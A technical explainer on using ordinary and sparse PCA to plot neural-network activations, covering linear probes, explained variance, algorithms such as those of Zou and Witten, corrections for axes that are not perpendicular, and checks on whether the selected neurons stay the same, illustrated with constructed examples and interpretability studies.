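# Sparse PCA plots of neural network activations and decision boundaries, and what they can show about interpretability claims

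## What a two-dimensional plot of activations contains

A two-dimensional activation plot is a scatter diagram of a neural network's internal states. Each dot stands for one input, such as a sentence, and its position condenses the hundreds or thousands of numbers that one layer of the network computed for that input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, make these plots to see whether different kinds of inputs, such as true and false statements, land in different places. They usually reduce the numbers to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data spread out most. Sparse PCA is a variant that builds each direction from only a few of the original numbers. The practice predates modern deep learning. Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991, according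 to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

### Activations, classes and probes

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. If the list has $d$ numbers, or coordinates, it defines one point in a space with $d$ axes. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines four language models whose layers have between 2,304 and 4,096 coordinates. Northeastern University's course page on the geometry of representations, *Week 4*, gives 768 to 12,288 as the typical range.

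Each layer of a language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the input, so the researcher has to choose which token's activation to plot. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted true and false statements using the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. When they used the last word instead, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

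The simplest summary of a class of labeled inputs is its class mean, the coordinate-by-coordinate average of all activations with that label. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means for true and false statements, the difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, is the arrow from $\mu_-$ to $\mu_+$.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. For an activation $x$ it computes a score

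$$w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $b$ a single number. In logistic regression, the most common version, the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability. A score of zero means a probability of one half, and the points where that happens make up the decision boundary, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Probes need testing on held-out data, examples that played no part in the training. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels at all, including random ones.

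A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which, according to the researcher, a concept such as true versus false varies. Both $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ and $w$ are candidates, and they can differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on two averages, whereas logistic regression adjusts $w$ to classify all the training examples. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical case in which truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression then classifies well by tilting $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. A "truth direction" on a plot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. A concept also need not have a direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond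 to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Ordinary PCA on four sentences

The following example is constructed. Suppose a layer has three neurons and produces these activations for four sentences:

| Sentence | Activation | Centred | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (9, 7, 3) | (4, 2, 1) | (4.24, 1.41) |
| Paris is in Japan | (7, 9, 1) | (2, 4, −1) | (4.24, −1.41) |
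| A whale is a fish | (3, 1, 1) | (−2, −4, −1) | (−4.24, 1.41) |
| A whale is a mammal | (1, 3, 3) | (−4, −2, 1) | (−4.24, −1.41) |

PCA starts by centring the data. The mean activation $\mu$ is (5, 5, 2), and subtracting it from each row gives the third column.

The next step is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Its entry for neurons $i$ and $j$ is the average, over the four sentences, of the product of their centred values:

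$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 0 \\ 8 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neurons 1 and 2 vary a lot and mostly in step. Neuron 3 varies little and independently of the other two.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only stretches, so that $Cv = \lambda v$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ is called the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along $v$ when $v$ has length 1. Here the eigenvalues are 18 for $v_1 = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, 2 for $v_2 = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and 1 for $v_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. A two-dimensional PCA plot uses the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, $v_1$ and $v_2$, because no other plane captures more of the variance.

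The plot displays each activation's scores on the two components. The score of an activation on component $k$ is $(x - \mu) \cdot v_k$. For "Paris is in France", the scores are $(4+2)/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$ on the horizontal axis and $(4-2)/\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ on the vertical axis. The four dots form the corners of a wide, low rectangle.

Colouring the dots by topic shows the two sentences about Paris on the right and the two about whales on the left, with a wide gap between them. If the dots are coloured by truth instead, the true sentences occupy two opposite corners and the false ones occupy the other two, so no straight line separates them. The dots stay in the same positions because the labels play no part in the calculation. Sparse PCA also takes only activations as input, and the colours are added afterwards.

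Neuron 3 has the value 3 for both true sentences and 1 for both false ones, so a probe with $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = -2$ scores the true sentences at +1 and the false ones at −1. PCA dropped this neuron, the only one that carried the distinction, because it had the least variance. Someone who saw only the second version might therefore conclude that this layer does not distinguish true from false.

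### Explained variance and in-plane share

Two numbers help in reading such a plot, and it is easy to take one for the other.

Explained variance is the share of the data's total variance that lies in the plotted plane. For ordinary PCA, it is the sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which here is $(18 + 2)/21$, or about 95%.

In-plane share concerns a single direction that somebody has chosen. Take a unit vector $u$, project it onto the plane and square the length of what remains. With perpendicular unit axes, which PCA guarantees and sparse PCA does not, this is

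$$s = (u \cdot v_1)^2 + (u \cdot v_2)^2.$$

A direction's in-plane share runs from 0, where the direction doesn't appear in the plot, to 1, where it appears at full length. In the example, the topic means differ by (6, 6, 0), which lies along $v_1$, so the topic direction has an in-plane share of 1. The truth means differ by (0, 0, 2), which has an in-plane share of 0, so both truth means land on the same spot in the middle of the plot. The explained variance is 95% in both cases. The plotted distance between two class means is their true distance multiplied by the square root of the share, so at a share of 0.25 they appear half as far apart as they are.

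In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At layer 12, the first two ordinary principal components explained 94.3% of the variance. The first component alone explained 92.2%, and it matched the length of the activation vector almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99995). After Lee scaled every activation to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. The four kinds of statement never formed stable clusters in the plots. Linear probes could still distinguish coherent from incoherent statements on held-out families of examples, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class, 0.5 for guessing) of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. The study is small and its coherent examples were all control sentences, which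 may partly explain the probe result. The finding about vector length does not depend on the labels.

Poulis and colleagues, by contrast, set their horizontal axis along the truth direction of a trained probe instead of using either kind of PCA. Their vertical axis was the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it. The truth direction therefore has an in-plane share of exactly 1 in every plot. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variance along the truth direction ranged from 0.49% of the total, for arithmetic with three operations, to 29.3%, for statements that join two facts about cities. The variance explained by the whole plane was a poor guide to how clearly the classes separated. It was 22% for negated statements about cities, where true and false statements formed distinct clusters, and 44% for a task that involved counting over lists of five cities, where the two were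 almost indistinguishable.

### Axes with names

In the four-sentence example, the first component is easy to describe because it mixes neurons 1 and 2 and leaves out neuron 3. In a real layer, an ordinary component typically gives some weight to every one of several thousand neurons, so the horizontal axis has no short description. Sparse PCA also looks for high variance, but it allows each axis only a few coordinates. People want it because each axis can then be labeled with a list of, say, five neurons that a reader can inspect. The list is useful to the extent that single neurons are sensible units, and some recent evidence is encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks describe its computations as sparsely as the features that purpose-built decomposition networks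 extract. The restriction reduces the variance explained, since a plane with limited axes cannot explain more than the best unrestricted one. Most published activation plots use ordinary PCA, as do all the published PCA results in this section, and clear examples of activation plots made with sparse PCA are hard to find.

### What people draw, and what they conclude

A plot usually shows dots coloured by class, a marker for each class mean, and a line for a classifier's decision boundary. The line needs careful interpretation because a flat surface in 4,096 dimensions does not generally become a line when projected onto two. Readers tend to conclude from such a plot that a concept is present in the layer, that it is absent, that the network represents it linearly, or that the network uses it.

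When a plot shows that activations carry a distinction, it usually also shows that the distinction is linear. Marks and Tegmark saw "clear linear structure" when they plotted statements from the 2023 models LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, with true statements separating from false ones on the top two components. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) interprets a similar separation in two newer models as agreement with its probes, because PCA is linear and so "mirrors what the linear probe sees". This reasoning is sound when the plot shows a separation. Each score is a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant, so any straight line that separates the dots corresponds to a flat boundary that separates the same activations in the full space. But a probe can also find a separation that the plot doesn't show, because the probe uses the labels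 and every coordinate, while PCA ignores the labels and keeps two axes.

Even a clean separation between two classes does not show which concept separates them. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets to vary in little besides truth. Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the problem can remain even with this precaution. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements but labeled almost all negated statements incorrectly. The feature these probes detected was therefore correlated with truth in plain statements, but the correlation reversed when the statements contained the word "not".

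A plot that shows two classes separated is stronger evidence about the full activations than a plot that shows them mixed. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) plotted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for two sets of untidy, open-domain claims and found true and false thoroughly mixed. They describe this in a caption as a sign of "limited linear separability". But their linear probes, which predicted the model's True or False answer, kept some discriminative power on the same claims. The text of the paper gives a better explanation for the mixing, which is that vocabulary and syntax dominate the directions of greatest variance in longer sentences. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects the detection of false answers, is more careful. Correct and incorrect answers also overlap in its PCA plots,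 but it does not treat the plots alone as evidence of inseparability, because two components hold only a small fraction of the variance. It bases that claim on probes that use the full activation, which has 3,072 numbers in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

A plot can't show the last conclusion, that the network uses the concept. A layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use, and Barez and colleagues make this point even about highly accurate probes. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation along the proposed direction, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark ran experiments of this kind and got their models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Their case that the models use a truth direction depends on those experiments and doesn't need the plots.

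## Computing a sparse PCA projection

To make a sparse PCA plot, a researcher computes two lists of weights, most of them zero, and uses them to turn each activation into two scores. The work goes in this order:

1. Put the activations in a matrix, one row per input, and set some rows aside as held-out data.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, and decide whether to divide each column by its standard deviation.
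3. Decide how many neurons each axis may use.
4. Fit two components, starting the calculation from several different points.
5. Refit on resampled rows and compare the lists of neurons.
6. Compute the scores and the explained variance with formulas that allow for axes that are not perpendicular.

The details depend on which definition of a sparse component the software uses, and several are current.

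### A limit on the number of neurons

Let $X$ be the matrix of centred activations, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and let $C$ be its covariance matrix. The most direct definition makes a sparse component the weight vector $v$ that solves

$$\max_v \; v^\top C v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top v = 1, \quad \|v\|_0 \le k.$$

Here $v^\top C v$ is the variance of the scores, and $\|v\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. If $k = d$, the solution is the ordinary first component. In the four-sentence example, $k = 2$ also gives the ordinary component, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because that component has only two non-zero weights. With $k = 1$, the solution is the single neuron with the largest variance, which can be either neuron 1 or neuron 2 because both have variance 10.

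The hard part is choosing the neurons. For any given set of $k$ neurons, ordinary PCA on those columns alone quickly finds the best weights. But a layer with 4,096 neurons has about $9.6 \times 10^{15}$ sets of five. A search can rule out many of these sets without checking them, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

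Thresholding ordinary PCA, which means keeping the $k$ largest weights and setting the others to zero, can select the wrong variables. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006) gives a constructed example with ten variables: four noisy copies of a factor A, four of a factor B, and two of a third factor that is mostly B with some A mixed in. The best first component with four variables uses the four copies of B. Thresholding picks two copies of B and both copies of the mixture, because the mixture has slightly larger weights in the ordinary component (0.401 against 0.395). The resulting component explains 38.8% of the variance, against 40.9% for the correct choice. On an activation plot, a mistake like this could put the wrong neurons in the axis label while barely moving the points.

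Thresholding isn't always worse. Zou and colleagues also tried it on gene-expression data with 16,063 genes and 144 samples, a shape closer to that of a table of activations. Thresholding explained slightly more variance than their own method for the same number of genes, and only about 2% of the genes the two methods selected differed. It is a reasonable baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Penalties in place of the limit

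Most software replaces the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values, $\|v\|_1$, which is much easier to optimise. Penalising this sum still sets some weights to exactly zero, because the penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is. A neuron drops out if it contributes less than its weight adds to the penalty.

Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition, with applications to sparse principal components*, solve

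$$\max_{u,v} \; u^\top X v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|u\|_2 \le 1, \quad \|v\|_2 \le 1, \quad \|v\|_1 \le c.$$

The vector $u$ has one entry per input. For any given $v$, the best $u$ is the list of scores $Xv$ scaled to length 1. The $v$ that solves this problem also maximises $v^\top C v$ under the same limits, so the problem is the direct definition with the limit on the number of non-zero weights replaced by a limit on the sum of their absolute values. A unit vector with at most $k$ non-zero weights always has $\|v\|_1 \le \sqrt{k}$, so setting $c = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ admits every five-neuron component. It also admits some components with more than five neurons, so the researcher still has to count the non-zero weights.

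Zou and colleagues treat the search for components as a regression problem:

$$\min_{A,B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - A B^\top x_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\beta_j\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_{1,j} \|\beta_j\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^\top A = I.$$

For a two-dimensional plot, $B$ compresses each activation $x_i$ to two numbers and $A$ expands them back to $d$. The columns $\beta_j$ of $B$, scaled to length 1, are the sparse components. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The middle term, a ridge penalty, keeps the solution well defined when there are more neurons than inputs. The last term, a lasso penalty, sets some entries of $B$ to zero. Without the lasso penalty, the method returns exactly the ordinary principal components.

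Python users are most likely to meet scikit-learn's *SparsePCA*, which uses a form known as dictionary learning. With the components as the columns of $V$ and the scores in $T$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X - T V^\top\|_F^2 + \alpha \|V\|_1,$$

where the first term is half the sum of squared reconstruction errors and no column of $T$ may be longer than 1. The penalty here falls on the patterns that rebuild the activations. In the objective of Zou and colleagues it falls on the weights that produce the scores. Ordinary PCA makes no difference between the two, but sparse PCA does, and this affects how a reader should interpret the list of neurons.

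### One alternating step

Each of these objectives has two sets of unknowns and becomes easy when one of them is held still, so the algorithms alternate. In the version by Witten and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

1. Compute the scores $Xv$ with the current weights, and scale them to length 1 to get $u$.
2. Compute $a = X^\top u$, which measures how strongly each neuron varies with those scores.
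3. Soft-threshold $a$: move every entry towards zero by an amount $\Delta$, and set to zero any entry that would cross it.
4. Scale the result to length 1. This is the new $v$.

The rounds continue until the weights stop changing. As a formula, soft-thresholding is $S(a_j, \Delta) = \text{sign}(a_j)\max(|a_j| - \Delta, 0)$.

Suppose there are four neurons, with $a = (5, 3, 1, 0.5)$ and $\Delta = 1$. Subtracting 1 from each entry and setting negative results to zero gives $(4, 2, 0, 0)$. Dividing by the length of this vector, $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, gives the new weights $(0.894, 0.447, 0, 0)$. The third and fourth neurons no longer affect the scores, but their weights can become nonzero again in the next round, because step 2 recomputes $a$ for every neuron.

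In Witten and colleagues' algorithm, the user sets $c$ instead of $\Delta$. Each round uses binary search to find the $\Delta$ that makes the absolute values of the weights add up to $c$. In the example they add up to 1.34, so setting $c = 1.34$ would have given the same threshold. With $\Delta = 0$ the rounds reduce to the power method, a standard way of computing the ordinary first component.

Soft-thresholding changes the relative weights of the neurons it keeps. The first two entries started in the ratio 5 to 3 and ended at 2 to 1. Keeping the two largest entries unchanged and rescaling would preserve the ratio and give $(0.857, 0.514, 0, 0)$. *Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions* (2018) draws the same contrast between selecting variables and shrinking them. If the exact weights matter, the researcher can use the penalty only to choose the neurons and then run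 ordinary PCA on those columns, which gives the weights that capture the most variance for that set.

The algorithm of Zou and colleagues alternates between fitting each column of $B$ by penalised regression with $A$ fixed, and updating $A$ with $B$ fixed. The update uses a singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation that also underlies ordinary PCA. The version meant for many inputs is practical only for perhaps 100 variables or fewer. For data with thousands of variables, they let $\lambda$ grow without limit, which reduces the regression for $B$ to a single soft-thresholding operation.

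### Centring and scaling

Both kinds of PCA require centred activations. Without centring, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the average activation, a direction that has little to do with how inputs differ. The mean must be computed from the rows used for fitting, and the same mean is then subtracted from held-out activations. scikit-learn stores it for this purpose.

The choice of whether to scale the activations can greatly change a plot. Dividing each column by its standard deviation replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, which Zou and colleagues prefer when variables have different scales. In the four-sentence example, neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 and neuron 3 is uncorrelated with both. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.8, 1 and 0.2, and the component with eigenvalue 1 is neuron 3, which carries truth. After scaling, the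 vertical axis therefore separates the true sentences from the false ones, both in ordinary PCA and in sparse PCA with $k = 2$. The unscaled plot of the same layer did not show this separation.

Scaling gives a neuron that barely varies as much influence as one that varies a lot, even if the small variation is noise. It also means that distances on the plot no longer match distances in activation space. The neurons of one layer usually have comparable units, so leaving them unscaled is a sensible default unless one or two neurons with enormous variance dominate both axes. The caption should say whether the neurons were scaled.

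Scaling each row to the same length is a separate operation. It is worth considering before fitting because activation length accounted for nearly all of the first component in Lee's ordinary PCA plots of Gemma 3 4B.

### How sparse, how many at once, and where to start

A limit $k$ has the advantage that it means something to the reader: each axis uses at most five neurons. A penalty is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the data. For a single component in scikit-learn's objective, a neuron drops out when

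$$\sqrt{n}\, s\, |r| \le \alpha,$$

where $s$ is the neuron's standard deviation and $r$ is its correlation with the scores. With 1,000 inputs, neurons of standard deviation 1 and the default $\alpha = 1$, only neurons with a correlation below about 0.03 disappear. The default can therefore leave thousands of neurons on an axis that the plot's caption calls sparse. Doubling the number of inputs means raising $\alpha$ by a factor of about 1.4 to keep the same list. scikit-learn has no setting for $k$, so a user who wants five neurons has to try a range of values for $\alpha$ and count.

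*Eigenvectors from Eigenvalues Sparse Principal Component Analysis (EESPCA)* (2020) describes the need to tune the sparsity as a limitation of all existing methods. Witten and colleagues offer an automatic way to tune it. They hide a tenth of the entries of $X$, scattered across rows and columns, fit the component to the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden entries. They repeat this for ten different tenths and choose the $c$ with the smallest average error. They add that someone who only wants to describe a data set can instead pick a small $c$ that gives the desired sparsity. Labeling an axis is a descriptive use, and the $c$ that best predicts the hidden entries may well produce a component with hundreds of neurons.

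Computing the explained variance for a range of settings helps show how much each extra neuron adds. Zou and colleagues did this for a classic data set with 180 observations of 13 variables. Their first two sparse components used seven and four variables and together explained 42.0% of the variance, by a formula discussed below, while the first two ordinary components explained 50.7%. In the gene data, the loss was smaller even though a much larger share of the variables was dropped. The leading component explained 40% of the variance with 2.5% of the genes, compared with 46% with all of them. Neither data set comes from a neural network, so these figures can't be used to predict how much variance sparse components would explain in a language model's layer.

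The two components can be fitted one at a time or jointly. Witten and colleagues fit one component, subtract its contribution from $X$ and fit the next to the remainder, so the first axis stays the same however many components follow. Zou and colleagues fit all components jointly, as does scikit-learn. A joint fit can balance one axis against another, but the first two of ten components generally differ from the components of a two-component fit. For a two-dimensional plot, a joint fit should therefore have exactly two components.

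On breast cancer data with 89 samples, Witten and colleagues found that their sequential method explained substantially more variance than the joint method at equal sparsity. The two methods also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting components one at a time. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019) discuss a known weakness of the sequential approach in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*. When components are not perpendicular, subtracting the second can put back some of what the first subtraction removed. This matters from the third component onwards, so two-axis plots are mostly unaffected.

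The starting point matters because alternating steps can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Witten and colleagues say their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Both they and Zou and colleagues recommend starting from the ordinary components, while *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* presents the Witten algorithm with random starting vectors. Trying both takes little computation, so a user can run the algorithm once from the ordinary components and perhaps 20 times from random vectors, then keep the result with the best objective value. Changing `random_state` in scikit-learn is not enough to produce random starts, because the fit begins from a singular value decomposition of the data unless the user supplies starting values through `U_init` and `V_init`.

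### Explained variance when the axes are not perpendicular

Ordinary principal components are perpendicular to one another, and their scores are uncorrelated. Zou and colleagues note that only ordinary components have both properties, so sparse components lack at least one, and most sparse PCA algorithms guarantee neither.

Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances 10 and 1, for a total of 11, and the fitted components are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The scores on $v_1$ have variance 10, and the scores on $v_2$ have variance $0.64 \times 10 + 0.36 \times 1 = 6.76$. These add up to 16.76, or 152% of the variance in the data, because the components point in similar directions and the sum counts much of the first neuron's variance twice.

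The correct figure is the variance of the data after projection onto the plane that the components span. With the components as the columns of $V$, the projection matrix is $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, and the explained share is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(PCP)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\left((V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top C V\right)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the example the two components span the whole plane, so the answer has to be 11 out of 11, and the formula gives $(16.76 - 12.8)/0.36 = 11$. If a third, uncorrelated neuron had variance 4, the share would be 11/15, or 73%, while the simple sum would give 112%. Witten and colleagues use this formula and credit it to Shen and Huang's *Sparse principal component analysis via regularized low rank matrix approximation* (2007).

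Zou and colleagues proposed a different correction, and it is the one behind their 42.0%. They count the first component's variance in full and then add only the part of the second component's variance that the first component's scores cannot predict. The result depends on which component comes first:

| Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two variances | 16.76 |
| Zou and colleagues' formula, $v_1$ first | 10.36 |
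| Zou and colleagues' formula, $v_2$ first | 7.29 |
| Projection onto the plane | 11 |

Zou and colleagues knew about the dependence on order but considered it harmless because PCA has a natural order. But neither order gives 11 here. Camacho and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data without noise, where explained and residual variance should add up to 100%. When they applied the joint algorithm of Zou and colleagues to one data set with overlapping components and computed the variance from uncorrected scores, the total was 255%. With corrected scores, the total was 82% using the Zou formula and exactly 100% using the projection formula. The projection formula also gave 100% for all the other algorithms.

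Opinions differ slightly on when the simple sum fails. *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (2020) warns against adding variances if the weights are not perpendicular or if the scores are correlated. The algebra in Camacho and colleagues' appendix confirms that only the angle between the components matters for the variance in the plotted plane. In the four-sentence example, with $k = 1$ and one component fitted after the other, the axes are neuron 1 and neuron 2, which are perpendicular. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8, yet the variances add up correctly to $10 + 10 = 20$. This is the same 95% of the total that ordinary PCA explained, because the plane is the same. The dots form the same rectangle, now lying along the diagonal, and the plot still does not show truth.

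### Scores on slanted axes

Overlapping components also distort the layout of the dots, because a scatter plot draws its axes at a right angle. The components $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, for example, are only about 37 degrees apart.

Consider an activation that lies at $(0, 3)$ after centring, a distance of 3 from the mean. The usual scores, $x \cdot v_1$ and $x \cdot v_2$, are 0 and 1.8, so the dot appears 1.8 units from the centre. Camacho and colleagues recommend the corrected scores

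$$t = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top x,$$

which are the amounts of each component that best rebuild the activation. They come to $-4$ and 5, because $-4v_1 + 5v_2 = (0, 3)$. These scores are right for reconstruction, but on perpendicular axes they put the dot 6.4 units from the centre.

The corrected scores also undermine the axis label. The component $v_1$ contains only neuron 1, but its corrected score works out as $x_1 - 1.33x_2$, which depends on neuron 2 as well. scikit-learn's `transform` function computes scores of this kind with a small ridge penalty:

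$$t = (V^\top V + \rho I)^{-1} V^\top x, \quad \rho = 0.01 \text{ by default}.$$

Its documentation explains that a simple projection won't work because nothing forces the components to be perpendicular. When they are perpendicular, the penalty only shrinks every score by about 1%, which doesn't change the shape of the plot. The explained variance should still come from $V$, not from the shrunken scores.

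To show true distances within the plane, the researcher can keep $v_1$ as the horizontal axis and replace $v_2$ with the unit vector in the same plane that is perpendicular to $v_1$. In the example, this vector is $(0, 1)$, and the activation correctly appears at $(0, 3)$. The drawback is that the new vertical axis may use neurons from both lists.

A simpler solution is to keep the lists from overlapping. After fitting the first component, the researcher removes its neurons from the data and fits the second component to the remaining columns. Two components with no neuron in common are always perpendicular. The usual and corrected scores then agree, the variances add up, distances are correct and each score depends only on the neurons in its label. The second axis may explain somewhat less variance than it otherwise would, which seems acceptable for a plot. *A constrained singular value decomposition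 method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* describes a more general method that makes the components sparse and perpendicular at once.

If the components overlap, the formula for the in-plane share of a unit direction $u$ needs the same correction as the explained variance and becomes $s = u^\top P u$. For $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ in the example, adding the squared dot products gives 1.64, but a share can't exceed 1. The corrected formula gives 1.

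### What a neuron's absence from the list means

A neuron with zero weight is not used to calculate the score, but its activation can still covary with the score. *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* distinguishes weights from loadings, which are the covariances between the scores and the original variables. In ordinary PCA, a component's loadings are proportional to its weights, and many papers, including that of Zou and colleagues, use "loadings" for both. Most sparse PCA methods make the weights sparse but not the loadings.

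With $k = 1$ in the four-sentence example, the first component can be neuron 1 alone, with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and loadings $(10, 8, 0)$. The caption "horizontal axis: neuron 1" would correctly describe how the scores are computed, but neuron 2 also varies along that axis, and the scores predict 64% of its variance. To find out what else varies, the researcher can compute the covariance of the scores with every neuron in the layer, which takes one matrix multiplication.

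### Checking that the same neurons come back

People use sparse PCA to get a list of neurons for each axis, but that list can be much less stable than the plot. In the four-sentence example with $k = 1$, neurons 1 and 2 tie for the first axis. Leaving out "Paris is in France" or "A whale is a mammal" makes neuron 2 the first axis, with a variance of 11.6 against 6.2 for neuron 1. Leaving out either of the other two sentences makes neuron 1 the first axis by the same margin. Exact ties are rare in real layers, but groups of strongly correlated neurons can make the list unstable in much the same way.

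The standard way to test whether the selection of neurons is stable is to draw $n$ rows at random with replacement and repeat the whole fit, including the centring, the scaling and any automatic choice of penalty, perhaps 100 times. Components can change sign or swap places between fits, so the researcher first pairs each new component with the original component it most resembles, then counts how often each neuron appears. A neuron that appears in 95 of 100 lists belongs in the axis label, and one that appears in 30 probably does not. Printing these frequencies next to the neurons takes little space.

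Another way to compare two lists is to divide the number of neurons they share by the number of distinct neurons across the two lists. Lists of five that share three neurons score 3/7, or 0.43. Chance is too weak a standard for this score, because two random sets of five from 4,096 neurons share 0.006 neurons on average. Lists with one neuron in common easily exceed that, but a label that is wrong about four neurons out of five is of little use.

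Resampling should match how the inputs were generated. Many interpretability data sets fill a few templates with different names, as in "The city of Paris is in France". If the researcher resamples single sentences, nearly identical ones appear in every sample and make the list look more stable than it is. Resampling whole templates, or all the sentences about one city together, estimates its stability more accurately.

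When the lists do vary, refitting the same rows from different starting points shows whether the algorithm is the cause. If it isn't, the next step is to check whether the old and new components give similar scores to the same held-out inputs. Comparing the directions themselves can mislead. In the four-sentence example, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the scores are highly correlated but the lists change, several neurons are interchangeable. The arrangement of the dots is then reproducible, and the label should name all of these neurons instead of the few that one fit selected.

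## Choosing between sparse and ordinary PCA for network activations

Sparse PCA assumes that individual neurons in the plotted layer mean something. Ordinary PCA does not need this assumption, because its plot stays the same when the coordinate system changes.

Suppose a researcher rotates activation space, replacing every activation $x$ with $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. Distances and angles between activations do not change. The covariance matrix becomes $RCR^\top$, its eigenvectors become $Rv_k$ with the same eigenvalues as before, and the scores are

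$$(Rx - R\mu) \cdot (Rv_k) = (x - \mu) \cdot v_k.$$

Applying an orthogonal matrix $R$ to the activations leaves every dot in an ordinary PCA plot where it was, except that an axis may flip, since the sign of a component is arbitrary. This isn't true of sparse PCA, because $Rv$ usually has many non-zero weights even when the component $v$ has few. In general, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves a sparse plot unchanged.

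In the four-sentence example, rotating the axes for neurons 1 and 2 by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The three coordinates now have variances of 18, 2 and 1, and the ordinary PCA plot does not change. With $k = 1$, the first sparse axis was a single neuron with 10 of the 21 units of variance before the rotation, and is a single coordinate with 18 units after it.

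Ordinary PCA can also depend on the coordinates if each one is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The original neurons already had that standard deviation, and the eigenvalues were 1.8, 1 and 0.2. After the 45-degree turn, the three coordinates are uncorrelated, so their correlation matrix is the identity. All three eigenvalues are then 1, and every direction has the same variance. Scaling each activation vector to the same length does not create this dependence, because a rotation does not change lengths.

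### The same concept in two coordinate systems

The effect can be much larger in a high-dimensional layer. In this constructed example, a layer has 1,000 coordinates and two equally common classes. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently with variance 1. The class means are 6 apart along a direction $u$ that weights every coordinate equally, by $1/\sqrt{1000}$.

With unlimited data, ordinary PCA finds $u$ exactly. The class means lie 3 units on either side of the centre, so the variance along $u$ is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, while every perpendicular direction has variance 1. A threshold halfway between the means classifies $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%, of examples correctly, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

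A component limited to 10 coordinates does best with a weight of $1/\sqrt{10}$ on each. Its cosine with $u$ is

$$10 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} = 0.1.$$

The gap between the class means along this axis is $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$, and the midpoint threshold is right $\Phi(0.3)$, or about 62%, of the time. Larger limits help only slowly:

| Coordinates allowed | Cosine with $u$ | Gap between means | Correct |
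|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 83% |
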